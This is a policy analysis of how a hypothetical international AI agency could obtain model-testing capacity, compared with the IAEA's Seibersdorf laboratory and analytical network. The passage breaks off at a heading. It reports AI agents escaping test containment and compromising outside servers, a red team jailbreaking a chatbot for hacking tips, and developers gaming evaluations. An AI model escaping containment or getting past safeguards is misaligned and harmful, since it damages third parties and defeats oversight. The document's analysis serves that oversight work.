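# Where an international AI agency would get its testing capacity: its own laboratory, seconded staff, accredited private evaluators or a network of national institutes

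## What would an international AI agency have to test, and how often?

An international AI agency would be an intergovernmental body with a mandate to assess frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. No such agency exists. The companies that build the models do most of the testing, and several governments also test them through national institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Proposals for an agency vary, but many attach consequences to what a model can do, such as a country losing its certificate or a developer having to pause. An agency with these powers would need test results that it can defend to governments with strong reasons to dispute them.

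The usual way to assess an AI model is an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. In a common kind of cyber evaluation, testers build a simulated company network, give the model access to one machine and see whether it can reach a protected file. Developers run such tests on their own models and publish results in documents called system cards. The EU, the US and China all have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their systems' capabilities. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from UN advisers, treats this self-reporting as useful but not as a replacement for external oversight.

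### The proposals, and what exists in December 2026

An international AI agency is most often compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material into weapons. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* quotes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for a similar authority that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict deployment. Miles Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* reduces the idea to access and credibility. The agency would know where the largest data centres are, could inspect them, and could audit the systems trained or run there against agreed standards. Its credibility would come from rigorous procedure and a highly international staff, so that almost all parties trust it to establish the facts.

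The IAEA does not punish violations itself. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that it inspects, weighs evidence and makes recommendations to the UN Security Council and member states, whose politics determine what happens next. The OPCW, the chemical-weapons inspectorate, is similarly limited. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council then blocked anything stricter. Brundage draws a similar lesson from Iran, which was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. In both cases enforcement was weaker than the fact-finding, which was mostly sound. This is a reason to give an AI agency the job of fact-finding, which is easier to copy than enforcement.

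Regroup Playbook instead favors copying the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards in 19 technical annexes and leaves national regulators to implement and enforce them. A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues also works through states: an international body would certify a country's oversight of AI rather than license each company or model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews this proposal among many others, then recommends a treaty with a compute threshold, meaning that strict oversight would begin when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Auditors would then examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of national institutes would oversee the audits and have authority to pause development. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global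 Public Good* also starts from national authorities, with a body above them to make sure that states adopt model registration, disclosure and tripwires.

In October 2026 a group of scientists made a narrower proposal in an open letter, after several incidents in which models under test had escaped into real systems. The letter was signed by 463 people from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They Are Proven Safe* gives the letter's three main recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should contain them securely, and at first keep them air-gapped (cut off from outside networks). Governments and experts should establish an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models outside access and to record containment failures. Developers and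 testers should have to report such failures to that body, and the reports should eventually become public.

None of the three recommendations gives the new body any models to test. It would set containment rules for testing and receive reports when containment failed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter, and he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories partly agree with him. Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter, which attributes some breaches to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Such lapses make the incidents weaker evidence of what models can do, but they don't weaken the case for common containment rules, which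 are meant to prevent careless testing.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, is an existing intergovernmental organisation for AI. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), and 38 have now signed (Klerk.ru, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*). The agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua, 2026, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*). The RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists more modest functions for WAICO: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. It does not list model testing. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing in November, Iran suggested a department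 for AI ethics (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

The United States is not a member of WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported that China's ambassador was still inviting the US to join before November's APEC summit. Without US membership, WAICO would struggle to get access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it could not do the testing at present even if its members wanted it to.

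The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which builds a shared evidence base, and a Global Dialogue for governments, which next meets in May 2027. The national institutes have had a network since 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but it has no authority over developers. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures called for international red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to agree on a framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity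 and accountability?* outlines a division of labour in which independent evaluators would verify compliance, but says that who will hold each responsibility is unsettled.

### What one evaluation consumes

Whoever designs the simulated network needs to know how real intruders work, including which weaknesses turn up in the networks of hospitals or power companies and which steps most people who try an attack fail at. This knowledge is sensitive, and its equivalent in biology is even more so. A good test of whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen concentrates on the steps at which novices fail, and a list of those steps with the correct answers is itself dangerous if it is not kept secure. Governments hold much of this knowledge and do not share it freely.

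Testers then build a contained environment, setting up the machines, accounts, software flaws and defences and isolating them from the outside world. Isolation makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker would search the web and download tools. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes laboratories arguing over whether to allow internet access, which also lets the model reach systems and people outside the test. In July 2026 agents from a swarm of about 1,200 that OpenAI was testing got out of their environment and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning tools. OpenAI said afterwards that it would monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely as they worked, aiming to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. An agency that ran cyber tests would need similar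 containment and monitoring. The scientists' letter addresses anyone who tests cyber-capable models, so its air-gap default would apply to the agency too.

The next input is access to the model. More access allows more thorough testing but gives the developer more to worry about. Access ranges from ordinary customer queries, to a version with the safeguards switched off, to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If a tester with customer access asks the model to break into the network, it may refuse. The tester then learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about the model's underlying hacking skill, which anyone who stole the weights could use. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure that skill. With the weights, the tester can also train the model further on hacking problems and see how much it improves, but has to guard the weights against theft.

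A model rarely performs at its best on the first try. Elicitation is the work of getting its best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In the network test, it might mean giving the model a command line and a file for notes, splitting the job among several copies, or rewriting the instructions when the model stops too early. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the prompts alone can shift results significantly. Most of the skilled labour goes into elicitation. Someone has to read the transcripts and work out whether the model failed to find the flaw or was stopped by a broken password prompt in the test network.

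Repeated attempts also use more compute, the processor time needed to run the model. Suppose a model manages the break-in once in every twenty attempts on average. Ten attempts then give only a 40% chance of seeing it succeed (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and testers need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. Making 59 attempts on each of five networks, with each of three combinations of prompts and tools, takes 885 runs for one model in one domain. The extra runs are worthwhile because an attacker who can retry cheaply cares little about failed attempts.

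Luca Righetti argues, in Scholefield and colleagues' summary, that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a non-expert build a weapon. He would rather start with the evidence that would persuade policymakers and design tests to produce it. His hypothetical example is a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Such a trial would provide stronger evidence than a quiz, but it needs volunteers, a laboratory and a lot of time. Whether a failed test is reassuring also depends on how thoroughly the tester tried to elicit the capability. With the model above, a tester who stopped after ten attempts would see no successes six times in ten.

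UK AISI has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. An agency should therefore expect to report either that it found a capability or that it did not find one after a specified amount of testing. It could not meet a treaty requirement to certify safety, because no evaluator knows how to do so.

### How much testing, and how often

Developers released or announced at least seven notable models in September 2026: Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Two of these are debatable inclusions, since Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's lighter line and Xiaomi's model trailed the leaders. But Xiaomi published its model's weights, which nobody can recall, so testing before release matters more for it than for a model that its developer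 can withdraw. Fable 5.1 and Astra were tied at the top of Artificial Analysis's combined index on 7 September, but Opus 5.5 had passed both by the 29th.

The number of models in testing at any moment is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. At seven models a month and two weeks each, the agency would be testing three or four at once. At four weeks each, it would be testing six or seven. If it tested each model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, the two-week schedule would mean about ten evaluations in progress at any time, each with its own specialists. Two weeks is an assumption, and the time available depends mainly on how long before release the developer gives testers access. A shorter window reduces the number of models in testing at once but not the work each one requires, so the agency would have to put more people on each model or test less thoroughly.

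The agency's workload would depend mainly on the treaty's compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues review proposed thresholds that span a ten-thousandfold range, from 10²¹ operations (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI), with Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. A low threshold covers far more models, and the number grows as training gets cheaper. Brundage thinks that following the ten most capable models may be very feasible, because each involves investments of billions of dollars, and that following the top hundred would be much harder. An agency with a few dozen evaluators would do better to test only those ten, and test them properly. The list would need frequent revision. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also cited in the review, argue for updating compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

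Release dates are an imperfect trigger for testing. The Hugging Face breach, like the other incidents that Biometric Update describes, happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. An agency that saw models only just before release would have been too late for all of them. A model can also become more capable after release, when its developer updates it or users find better tools for it. Brundage describes a company disabling an important safety feature because it slows down automated AI research, a change that could take hours and that no scheduled evaluation would catch. The IAEA reaches its conclusions about each state roughly once a year. A yearly round would be close to useless for AI models. Something like a test before first internal use, another before release and more after major changes seems more suitable. On that schedule, September's seven models would need at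 least fourteen rounds of testing.

### Running a test, checking it, drawing the conclusion

Nothing obliges one organisation to do all of this work. Nuclear safeguards divide it, as the account in Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, makes clear. The operator of a facility counts and measures its nuclear material and submits an itemised list. The IAEA compares the list with what its inspectors find on site, and with open sources and information from other states. Then the IAEA alone draws the conclusion about whether the state is keeping its obligations. The party under inspection does much of the measuring, and the arrangement works because somebody else can catch it out. (Laboratory analysis of samples is divided as well, between the IAEA's own laboratory and national ones.)

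In the cyber evaluation, running the test means starting the model in the simulated network, eliciting its capabilities and recording what happens. Checking means reading the transcripts, repeating a sample of the runs and looking for signs that the testers gave up too soon. The official conclusion is a statement in the agency's name that the model can or cannot do a given thing, or that it has crossed a threshold in a treaty. A developer could run the test and a national institute could check it, while the agency draws the conclusion. It would be stranger for the agency to hand over the conclusion too, because it would then have little left to do.

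The split of testing work depends partly on who carries the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, in which case someone outside the company must run demanding tests. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, so developers would run most of the tests and the agency would mainly check them. Checking takes less compute but almost as much skill, because a checker who has never run such a test will find it hard to tell whether a model did poorly because it lacks the capability or because the tester made little effort.

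### Four designs and four criteria

There are four main ways to supply the people and machines:

- An in-house laboratory: the agency employs its own evaluators and owns or controls the compute and the test suites.
- Secondment: governments lend their evaluators to the agency, often while still paying their salaries. The tests run under the agency's authority, with staff who will later go home.
- Accredited evaluators: private companies or non-profits run the tests, after a recognised authority has certified their competence and independence.
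- A federated network: national institutes test under common rules, and the agency accepts their results on stated conditions. Some phased proposals begin here and add central capacity later.

Cost covers the money for staff, compute and secure buildings, and also the demand on the few people who can do the work. The agency would probably be hiring its evaluators away from national institutes.

An evaluator needs to be independent of both developers and governments. Developers control access to the models and sometimes pay for the testing, while governments may want a rival's model to look dangerous or a domestic company's to look harmless. A private evaluator may be independent of governments but still depend on the goodwill of the companies it tests. A national institute can resist pressure from companies and still have to obey its minister, and another country's government can block its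 access to models. Until October 2026, for example, the US government was blocking American laboratories from giving UK AISI early access to their models.

Speed is the time from getting access to having a result the agency will stand behind. It includes non-technical delays such as security clearances, contracts and votes among member states.

A design is politically feasible if the states that matter would agree to it and stay with it after it produced an unwelcome result. The United States and China matter most because most of the models in question come from developers based there. Transformer judged in 2025 that American opposition made concrete international governance unlikely, and in 2026 the US government preferred a voluntary accord with six companies, without formal enforcement. European support is also uncertain. A few days before the scientists published their letter, the EU's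 technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks of rogue AI systems.

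## How does the IAEA split testing between its own laboratory and national ones?

The IAEA combines two of the four designs. It runs its own laboratory at Seibersdorf, about 30 kilometres from Vienna, and sends part of the testing to the Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL), a group of laboratories run by member states and the European Commission. Both date from the 1970s, so there are about fifty years of experience with this arrangement and its weak points.

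IAEA inspectors collect two types of sample. Nuclear material samples are small quantities of uranium, plutonium or dissolved fuel from a facility's declared stock. The IAEA uses them to check a state's accounts, for instance whether a drum holds as much uranium as the operator has listed. Environmental samples are mostly dust that inspectors wipe off surfaces to look for undeclared nuclear activities. Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium leaves particles that are hard to clean away completely.

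### From the inspector's cloth to the conclusion

Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* describes how an inspector collects an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a clean cotton cloth from a packaged kit. The inspector puts each cloth in its own plastic bag, then packs the bags and paperwork in a larger one, which is carried to Seibersdorf by hand or sent by secure transport.

Every swipe goes first to Seibersdorf, where staff screen it for radioactivity and replace its identifying details with a code. They then keep it for the IAEA's Environmental Sample Laboratory or send it to one of 16 outside laboratories with the right qualification.

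The analysts measure, among other things, the proportions of different uranium and plutonium isotopes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and most power reactors use fuel with no more than 5%. If a plant has declared only reactor fuel and a particle from its floor contains 60% uranium-235, the state has to explain the discrepancy. The analysts need very little material; according to the IAEA (2012), some samples have as little mass as the DNA in a single human cell.

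The scientists who do this work do not know which country a sample came from. This protects the state's confidential information and makes it harder for an analyst to favour anyone. The second benefit matters more in the network than at Seibersdorf, because the network's laboratories belong to governments with interests of their own. A Russian analyst who cannot tell whether a swipe came from an ally or a rival cannot easily bias the result. American laboratories report their results to the US part of the network, according to *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples*, so the codes also limit what a government can learn about other states from its own laboratories. As a further protection, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the IAEA typically has two network laboratories analyse the same sample and checks whether their results are consistent.

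Nuclear material samples take a different route. *The Safeguards Analytical Laboratory*, a 1977 IAEA article, explains that inspectors prefer to measure material on the spot with instruments that leave it intact. When they can't, the inspector watches the operator weigh the material and then gets a representative sample from the operator. This step is a weak point because the party under inspection supplies the sample, so the inspector has to be present. The sample then goes to the Nuclear Material Laboratory, the other half of the Seibersdorf site, in a bar-coded container with a list of the measurements required.

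Results from the IAEA's own laboratory and from national ones go to IAEA evaluators, who compare them with what the state has declared. If the two don't match, the state has to clarify the inconsistency. A State Evaluation Group, made up of inspectors, analysts and other IAEA staff, then weighs the laboratory results alongside inspection data, satellite images and trade records. The findings appear in an annual report.

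### Who analyses what

The IAEA's Nuclear Material Laboratory analyses nearly all of the nuclear material samples. Its Environmental Sample Laboratory can analyse no more than 20% of the environmental samples, and the Network of Analytical Laboratories handles the rest. Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024), who all work for the IAEA, give these figures in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*.

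In 2023 the IAEA collected 600 environmental samples and 565 nuclear material samples. Seibersdorf analyses at most a fifth of the environmental samples, or 120, which leaves at least 480 a year for the network. Counting both types, Seibersdorf analyses at most 685 of 1,165 samples, or 59%. If two network laboratories still analyse each of the 480 environmental samples, the network does 960 analyses a year, an average of 60 for each of the 16 qualified laboratories.

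National laboratories had a head start in analysing swipes, which partly explains this split. Seibersdorf was analysing nuclear material by 1976, but hardly anyone used swipes for inspections then. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq wiped dust off equipment, and laboratories in several places, including the United States, analysed it. According to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*, a 1995 report for the US Congress, the results played a key part in exposing Iraq's weapons programme, which earlier inspections had missed. The IAEA began its own environmental sampling programme only in the mid-1990s.

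The network has grown slowly. GAO counted 15 outside laboratories in seven countries and the European Commission in 2005, and 19 in eight countries and the Commission by July 2012. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report to its General Conference, lists 26 laboratories in 13 states and the Commission. The states are Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seven of the laboratories are American, according to *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a web page of the Savannah River National Laboratory, which is one of the seven. A laboratory can qualify in any of five areas, such as analysing nuclear material, analysing swipes or making reference materials, so many of the 26 do not analyse swipes.

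China and Russia are both on this list, which is encouraging for anyone who wants rival governments to share testing work. But qualifying a new laboratory typically takes two to five years, according to Balsley and colleagues. In 2012 the IAEA was reviewing candidate laboratories in nine countries. China, Hungary and South Korea have since joined the network, but the 2025 list has no laboratory in Argentina, Belgium or Finland, which also had candidates in 2012.

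### Where the arrangement strains

The IAEA has had too little capacity to analyse swipe samples for much of the past twenty years. In 2005 GAO found that the network was working beyond its capacity, with results taking two to three months on average and sometimes as long as six. In 2024 Balsley and colleagues described a new shortfall. The number of environmental samples had risen from about 300 to 600 a year over the decade, while the network had barely grown. Fully processing a sample took a month longer on average than in 2019, mainly because the existing laboratories could not keep up.

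Balsley and colleagues wrote their paper partly to attract new laboratories, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage. Their starting figure of 300 also looks low beside the IAEA's 2012 fact sheet, which gives more than 400 swipes a year, although the two may count differently. Either way, the number of environmental samples, which the IAEA mostly sends to other laboratories, has risen recently. It grew by 27% in two years, from 473 in 2021. Over the same period, the number of nuclear material samples, which the IAEA analyses in-house, fell from 705 to 565.

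The network's workload grows faster than the total number of swipes. Seibersdorf's environmental laboratory is full, so each additional swipe has to go to the network. If Seibersdorf's capacity was already 120 swipes in 2021, the number sent to the network rose 36% in two years, from 353 to 480.

To get more samples tested, the IAEA can ask laboratories already in its network to take more, or it can find new ones. It especially needs new laboratories for bulk analysis, which measures the total uranium and plutonium on a cloth, and particle analysis, which examines individual specks. Both options depend on governments. The IAEA can't order a national laboratory to hire another analyst or buy another instrument, and a government that has lent its laboratory may have other uses for it. An international AI agency that relied on a network of national institutes would have the same problem when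 many models were released in one month.

### Why the IAEA built a laboratory, and who paid

National laboratories were already analysing samples for the IAEA in the early 1970s, but it decided to set up its own safeguards laboratory as well. Clark and Cook's 1975 article, also titled *The Safeguards Analytical Laboratory*, gave the reasons. The IAEA had to verify states' nuclear material independently, and the expanding nuclear industry was producing more samples, of more types, than the IAEA's general laboratory at Seibersdorf could handle. In 1973 the IAEA agreed to lease a new building of about 500 square metres from an Austrian research company, and it planned for about 15 scientists and a maximum of around 2,000 samples a year. In 2013 the IAEA described the purpose of its laboratories as "timely availability of impartial, fit-for-purpose analytical processes".

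The IAEA planned the network of national laboratories at the same time as its own laboratory at Seibersdorf. Seibersdorf would run quality control for the national laboratories by having them all measure common reference standards and by analysing duplicates of some of their samples. Even a small in-house laboratory could do this, because it would only have to repeat a fraction of their work.

The IAEA owned its laboratory but still depended on the host government. The laboratory needed an Austrian licence to work with plutonium, and in 1977 it was still operating under a limited one while the IAEA waited for a further agreement with Austria. A laboratory that tests AI models would not need a plutonium licence, but it would need a host country to provide power, security and staff visas.

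By the 2000s the building was out of date. The IAEA replaced it in the largest capital investment in its history, a project that also extended the environmental laboratory and secured the site. The Director General first asked the project team to deliver the minimum requirements for €65.9 million. By September 2013 the budget ceiling was €80.82 million for all approved activities, which went beyond those minimum requirements, and the IAEA was still nearly €8.9 million short. The modernisation cost roughly half of the IAEA's regular safeguards budget for 2022, which was €152 million.

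Most of the money did not come from the IAEA's regular budget. In December 2012 GAO broke down the estimated cost, then $112 million, as follows:

| Source | Amount (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| IAEA regular budget, to 2013 | 32.0 |
| United States | 21.0 |
| Other donors, given or pledged | 30.1 |
| Further contributions expected | 11.9 |
| Still to raise | 17.3 |

The regular budget covered 29% of the total and the United States another 19%. When the new building opened in 2013, the Director General thanked 16 states and the European Union for their donations, and Austria for making land available. He also asked for more donations "of any size - but ideally large". Britain contributed €500,000, according to the UK government's *UK Safeguards Support for the IAEA* (2013). China and Russia were not among the donors the Director General thanked, but both now take part in the system through their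 laboratories in the network.

The IAEA's new Nuclear Material Laboratory was authorised to operate in December 2015, a little over four years after the ground-breaking. Kuno, Claude and colleagues (2016), who worked for the IAEA, report in *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* that the project finished on schedule and slightly under its approved budget, and that sample analysis continued throughout the move. In 2012 the IAEA had expected the laboratory to be in full operation by the end of 2014, so "on schedule" probably refers to a later timetable. Even so, an international organisation built a sensitive laboratory in about four years. The extension to the environmental laboratory took less than 18 months, according to the IAEA, which is less than the minimum time for qualifying an outside laboratory. The comparison slightly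 favours the extension, because the IAEA already had a site and trained staff.

### What changes when the sample is an AI model

Once an inspector has bagged a cloth swipe, the facility can no longer control it. A frontier model, by contrast, usually stays on its developer's servers, and an evaluator sends it tasks over a connection the developer controls. The developer can watch the tests, slow them down or end them. It could also connect the evaluator to a slightly different version than the one it plans to release, and the evaluator might not notice. Holding the weights would give the agency something closer to a swipe, but many developers would refuse to hand them over because stolen weights, unlike a stolen swipe, could be worth a great deal.

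In one respect, a model is easier to share between laboratories than a swipe, because testing doesn't use it up. A swipe carries a limited amount of dust, and some methods destroy the dust they analyse. Ten national institutes could test the same model on the same day, provided that the developer gave all ten access.

AI test results would be harder to compare than uranium measurements. Two laboratories that measure the same uranium should get the same result, so if they disagree by more than their instruments allow, at least one has made a mistake. Two institutes can test the same AI model competently and still disagree, because one put more work into eliciting its capabilities. If one finds that the model can break into a simulated network and the other doesn't, the agency should usually believe the first rather than average the two results, once it has checked the transcripts for cheating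 or a faulty test. Duplicate testing would still be useful for catching weak elicitation.

The IAEA can archive samples at its new Nuclear Material Laboratory and re-examine them if a question comes up later. A saved copy of an AI model is even easier to preserve than uranium, and a later evaluator with better tools might well find capabilities that the first one missed. But unless a treaty required the developer to keep that exact version and reopen access to it, an AI agency would depend on the developer to do so voluntarily.

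Swipe results also go out of date, because a plant keeps operating after the inspector leaves, but the IAEA can accept this because it draws its conclusions yearly. An AI agency could not accept the two to three months that GAO reported in 2005, since results for the models released in early September 2026 would have arrived in November or December, well after newer models had overtaken them. An AI network would need to return results within weeks, with evaluators ready before a model arrives.

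Anonymity would be the most serious loss if an AI agency copied this system. The IAEA can send a swipe sample to an American or Chinese laboratory in a plain container marked with a code, without revealing whose it is. A model may name its developer when asked. Even if the agency removed the name and passed all queries through its own servers, experienced testers would probably recognise the model from its style and abilities, since there are only a handful of leading developers. An American institute would know that it was testing a Chinese model, and vice versa. The agency would therefore have to consider nationality when choosing testers, and would probably have to assign at least two institutes from countries with different interests to any important result.

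### The samples that cannot travel

Samples of spent nuclear fuel are a better comparison for AI models than swipes are, because the IAEA cannot easily ship them. Spent fuel is so radioactive that an ordinary sample would need heavy shielding. The 1977 article describes the solution. At the reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve spent fuel to recover uranium and plutonium, staff dilute the sample 200 to 500 times while IAEA inspectors watch. Seibersdorf sends the plant precisely measured amounts of isotopes that the fuel hardly contains, such as uranium-233, and staff mix them into part of the sample. When the diluted sample reaches Seibersdorf, analysts measure the ratio of the fuel's own uranium to the added isotope. Because they know how much isotope was added, they can calculate the original amount of uranium from the ratio. The operator's staff can do much of the handling because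 the IAEA supplies the isotopes and watches the important steps.

In Rokkasho, Japan, the IAEA keeps an On-Site Laboratory at the reprocessing plant, where IAEA and Japanese scientists work together to analyse samples of the plant's nuclear material. In 2012 the laboratory was handling around 80 samples a year, with capacity for 350 once the plant was fully operating. At enrichment plants, inspectors can measure uranium samples on site with a system called COMPUCEA, which avoids the delay of shipping them.

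An AI agency could copy these arrangements at a developer's premises. Its staff could bring their own tests and watch the developer load the model. They could then compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights, and later compare it with the hash of the version the developer releases. The weights would never leave the building. With only a few leading developers to cover, the agency could afford resident teams, which it could not do for hundreds of companies.

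The comparison fails in one important respect, because a developer that runs the agency's tests on its own machines can record them, while a plant operator learns nothing useful from handling a little uranium-233. The developer could train its next model on the answers or teach it to do badly on that kind of question. The agency would have to keep writing new tests, or insist on a walled-off part of the data centre where agency staff control the logs. Japan accepted a shared laboratory at Rokkasho, a sensitive commercial site, which is some support for the second option. But Japan had already agreed to safeguards, and no AI developer has a comparable obligation.

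### What an AI agency could copy

The IAEA analyses few of the swipes itself but keeps control of them by receiving every one, removing identifying information and choosing who will test it. An AI agency could similarly obtain access to each model under a single agreement and then assign the testing to national institutes. Institutes would not have to negotiate with developers one by one, and a developer would find it harder to favour the institute it expected to be most lenient.

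The 1975 plan for duplicates and reference standards is also worth copying. An agency with a few dozen evaluators could not repeat every test, but it could repeat some without telling the institutes which ones. Governments could provide materials and expertise, as they do for the IAEA through their support programmes.

An AI agency would have to qualify national institutes differently. The IAEA can take two to five years to qualify a laboratory because nuclear measurements change little from one decade to the next. Any AI tests that an institute passed at the start of such a period would be out of date by the end, so the agency would do better to certify the institute's staff, security and working methods and recheck them often. It should also start before its treaty comes into force. If it waited and then took as long as the IAEA, it would have to rely on its own laboratory for its first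 years, whatever size that was.

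## What would it take to give an AI agency its own laboratory?

A laboratory for testing AI models would mostly fit in an ordinary office building with some locked rooms and a few racks of servers. It would need none of Seibersdorf's shielding or mass spectrometers. Most of the money would go on staff at first, but the cost of computing time could later overtake salaries, which would strain an agency with a fixed budget.

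### Teams, tests and locked rooms

An agency that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks would need a team of specialists in each area to write tests, elicit the model's best performance and read the transcripts. It would also need a fourth team of engineers to build simulated networks, keep them isolated and monitor what the models do inside them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some of them from the intelligence agencies.

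Writing the tests probably takes more people than running them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated the budget that CAISI, the US institute, would need to do everything the government has asked of it. The estimate is $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. IFP expects the development cost to fall over time, because finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates".

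That looks optimistic. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a test made up of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. By 29 October, humans or machines had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI (2026), the research group that runs the test. Open problems in mathematics are an extreme case because anyone can work on them, whereas strangers can't solve a simulated hospital network on a private server. But a network that is too hard for this year's models may well be too easy for next year's, so the agency should expect to keep its test-writers.

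The agency could buy some tests ready-made. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it made with the US institute (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). But published questions can end up in training data, so the agency would also need questions that it never shows to outsiders.

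The most sensitive test questions are harder to get. IFP assumes that CAISI would write its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already have the experts and the classified knowledge. An international agency has no such departments, so member states would have to share some of what they know about how weapons programmes fail with an office that employs each other's citizens, and some would refuse. An in-house laboratory is likely to be weakest here, and a bigger budget wouldn't help much.

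Some of the locked rooms hold dangerous test material, such as the biology questions and their answers. Others hold the machines on which models attack simulated targets, and the models must be kept from getting out. This is difficult even for a well-funded institute. AISI, the UK institute, has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its routine cyber tests. On 1 October 2026 it then described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

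### Three ways to reach a model

The cheapest way to test a model is through the developer's interface. The agency's staff send tasks from their own building, the model runs on the developer's servers, and its commands take effect in the agency's simulated network. This access is enough for a lot of useful testing. The Star reports that UK AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and get hacking tips from it.

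An agency that tests a model through the developer's interface has no weights to guard. It still has to protect its login, because access to an unreleased model would be worth stealing, and it has to contain whatever the model does in the test network. The bigger difficulty is that the developer can record every question, even if a contract forbids it. A biology test would therefore give a private company a list of the steps at which novices fail.

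The second way is to work at the developer's premises, as the IAEA does at Rokkasho. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest showing the most sensitive information on site to only part of an audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They want auditors to examine the model's internals, the training process and the allocation of compute, and to interview staff. The developer continues to guard the weights, while the agency has to keep its tests secret from the developer and vet its own people, who would know one company's secrets when they moved on to the next. Staffing this is affordable, at around $8 million a year for four residents at each of five developers, on IFP's figures. Getting a Chinese inspector into an American laboratory, or an American inspector into one in Hangzhou, would be much harder than paying for them.

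Even deep access leaves some doubt. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, of which only the highest lets auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Holding a model's weights would give the agency the most freedom in testing, since it could retrain the model, repeat an old test exactly and work without the developer watching. But the agency would need enough hardware to run the model and security good enough to stop a determined intelligence service. If six competitors deposited their weights, the agency's building would become a more attractive target than any one of theirs, and nobody can undo a theft of weights. It would be hard to fault developers for refusing to hand them over.

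Models with published weights are the exception, because anyone can download them. The agency doesn't have to guard them and can start retraining them on the day of release. They are also the main reason for an agency to have large computers of its own. When it tests a closed model through an interface, the model runs on the developer's hardware, and the agency's machines only have to run the simulated network. A sensible laboratory would therefore test closed models through interfaces and on the developers' premises, and would hold only weights that are already public.

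### What the British and American institutes cost

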